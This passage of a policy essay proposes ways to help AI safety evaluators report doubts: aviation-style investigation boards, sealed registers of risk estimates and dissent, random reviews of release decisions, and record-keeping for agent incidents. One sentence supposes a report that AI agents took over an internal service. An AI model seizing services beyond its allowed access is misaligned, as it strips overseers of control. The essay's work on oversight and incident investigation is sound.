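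METR and other private testing organisations are not on the list of people an evaluator may tell, so if she took her doubts to one of them, she would need another source of protection, such as a term in the testing contract. The European Union's general whistleblower law has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026 and covers contractors as well as employees. New York's labour law protects workers who disclose a substantial and specific danger to the public, though it was not written for AI.

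These laws help an evaluator who believes her company is doing something dangerous or illegal. An evaluator who now thinks she was wrong to rate a model as safe has no misconduct to report, except perhaps her own, and her employer can still treat her admission as evidence of poor work. Pilots, by contrast, have an incentive to report their own mistakes to NASA.

### Independent investigators

One proposal that goes further than present laws is a permanent AI investigation board modelled on the NTSB. It would mainly help uncover hidden doubts. Its investigators could take statements that courts and employers could not normally use, and they would not depend on the company for access. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach had neither advantage. The board could also start by investigating near misses, before the public began looking for someone to blame.

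The board would need the companies' help to understand their models. The NTSB lets outside experts and interested parties take part in its investigations, and Wei and Heim think this makes companies more willing to cooperate. A manufacturer that helps investigate its own aircraft has a stake in the result, so the board must write the conclusions itself.

Another proposal would place outside evaluators in AI companies before anything goes wrong. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlines legislation that would do this at the leading laboratories, require outside testing and let the government block risky training. OpenAI already lets four organisations assess it from inside, but it chose them and could presumably ask them to leave. Evaluators with a legal right to be there would have less reason to approve a doubtful model under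 pressure from the sales department.

A government evaluator might instead become too cautious, because she gets no credit for a successful launch, while she and her agency would face heavy criticism after a disaster. American child-welfare agencies removed more children when they were in that position. To limit this, the law could have her estimate a probability and leave the threshold to somebody who is also accountable for the consequences of delay. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected to Amodei's plan for another reason, calling it "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies already in the lead.

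### Who owns the decision?

An evaluator is less likely to distort her estimate if everyone knows that somebody else decided to release the model. The National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025) describes an argument by Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University, that every organisation developing or using potentially harmful AI should have a chief AI officer. A company could go further and have a named executive sign a statement for each release, giving the evaluator's estimate and the risk the company will accept. The executive and the evaluator would then be less likely to add separate safety margins without telling each other.

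Sharon Shoesmith held a post of this kind as a director at Haringey, and the minister removed her without hearing her side. An executive who expects the same treatment will lower her own threshold for acceptable risk, or look for an evaluator to share the blame. The rule that creates the post should therefore guarantee its holder a hearing. The executive would still have to explain why she accepted a 4% risk, and could lose her job if the explanation was bad.

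### Recording estimates and dissent

Dated probability estimates and written objections would limit hindsight bias and let an executive see who disagrees before making a decision. But these records could also become evidence in a lawsuit, so evaluators and their lawyers have a reason to keep them vague.

Copying the aviation rules would not solve this problem. Annex 13 protects what witnesses tell investigators after an accident, but documents written before the accident can generally still be obtained from whoever wrote them. An evaluator's estimate from the week before a release is more like a maintenance log than an interview with a mechanic, so the courts could still obtain a company's most useful records.

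Legislators could protect a register of evaluators' estimates and objections much as the law protects cockpit voice recordings. Those recordings capture what pilots say before a crash, and they are protected because investigators need them and pilots would otherwise be guarded. An outside body would hold the register under seal. Investigators could open it after an incident, but a court could do so only after a balancing test. The test results and the final report would not be sealed, so a company couldn't hide ordinary evidence of wrongdoing by filing it in the register. The executive would also have to receive the objections before the release, while they could still affect the decision.

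Evaluators might still keep doubts to themselves. Tara Behrend, a psychologist at Michigan State University, told the National Academies' workshop about surgical students who practised with an AI system that recorded their mistakes. They were so afraid of making one that they behaved unnaturally and learned less. Evaluators who have to record a probability for every doubt may stop thinking aloud, so they should be free to argue with colleagues before entering an estimate.

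### Looking at decisions that ended well

If a company investigates only its disasters, its staff will learn to fear missing real dangers and pay little attention to false alarms. Routine reviews of ordinary decisions would correct this. Suppose a company gets 400 security alerts in a year. Staff pause work for 100 of them and let it continue for the other 300, one of which leads to a breach. An inquiry into the breach would examine only that decision. A reviewer who also randomly sampled 20 pauses and 20 decisions to continue might find that 15 of the pauses had interrupted harmless work, and that staff had overlooked clear signs of danger in three of the decisions to continue. The company would then know that its staff were bad at telling dangerous alerts from harmless ones, and that pausing more often would not fix this.

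Choosing the cases for review at random also gives evaluators less reason to be defensive, because having a decision selected does not mean they have been accused of anything.

Refusals to release a model are harder to review than approvals, because nobody can observe what the model would have done in public. The company can still keep testing the model to see whether the danger that worried the evaluator appears. If no such danger appears in ten refused models, the company may be too cautious, but the tests could also have missed a very rare danger.

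Companies would need to keep the reviews separate from bonuses. Cristina Banks, of the University of California, Berkeley, warned the same workshop that rewarding people for having no accidents can lead them to stop reporting accidents. If a company rewarded its evaluators for having few decisions overturned, its reviewers might similarly become reluctant to overturn any.

### Where the comparison with aviation breaks down

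Pilots usually share the risk of a crash with their passengers, so a regulator can forgive a pilot's honest error without worrying that she will become careless. AI companies, by contrast, earn money from releases that may harm other people. Protecting an individual evaluator's testimony wouldn't change the company's incentives, but a company that escaped all liability by cooperating with investigators would have less reason to be careful.

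Aviation also has far more incidents to learn from. NASA can hide a pilot's identity by deleting her name, because thousands of pilots might have reported the same kind of near miss. But only a few companies build the most advanced AI models. A report that agents had taken over an internal service would identify the company to anyone in the field, and colleagues could probably work out who had been on call. An AI reporting system would therefore have to rely more on legal protection and less on anonymity.

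Evidence from an AI incident is also harder for investigators to reach than crash wreckage, because most of it is on the developer's computers. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, explain that investigators may need an agent's activity logs, its written reasoning, details of its training and information about the tools it used. Public databases seldom contain these. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep such records and give them to investigators on request, which a law could require. Investigators would also need to know who approved a test, who received the alerts and who advised letting it run. Without that information, they would again explain the agents' behaviour but not the company's.

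Victims may want the same records as investigators. When a safety body keeps a nurse's interview confidential, the patient can still get their own medical notes from the hospital. Someone harmed by an AI agent may have only the company's logs to ask for, and the company may regard those as trade secrets. If lawmakers want evaluators to speak freely, they will have to keep some of the evaluators' testimony confidential, even from victims, which is easier to justify if victims have a right to the logs.
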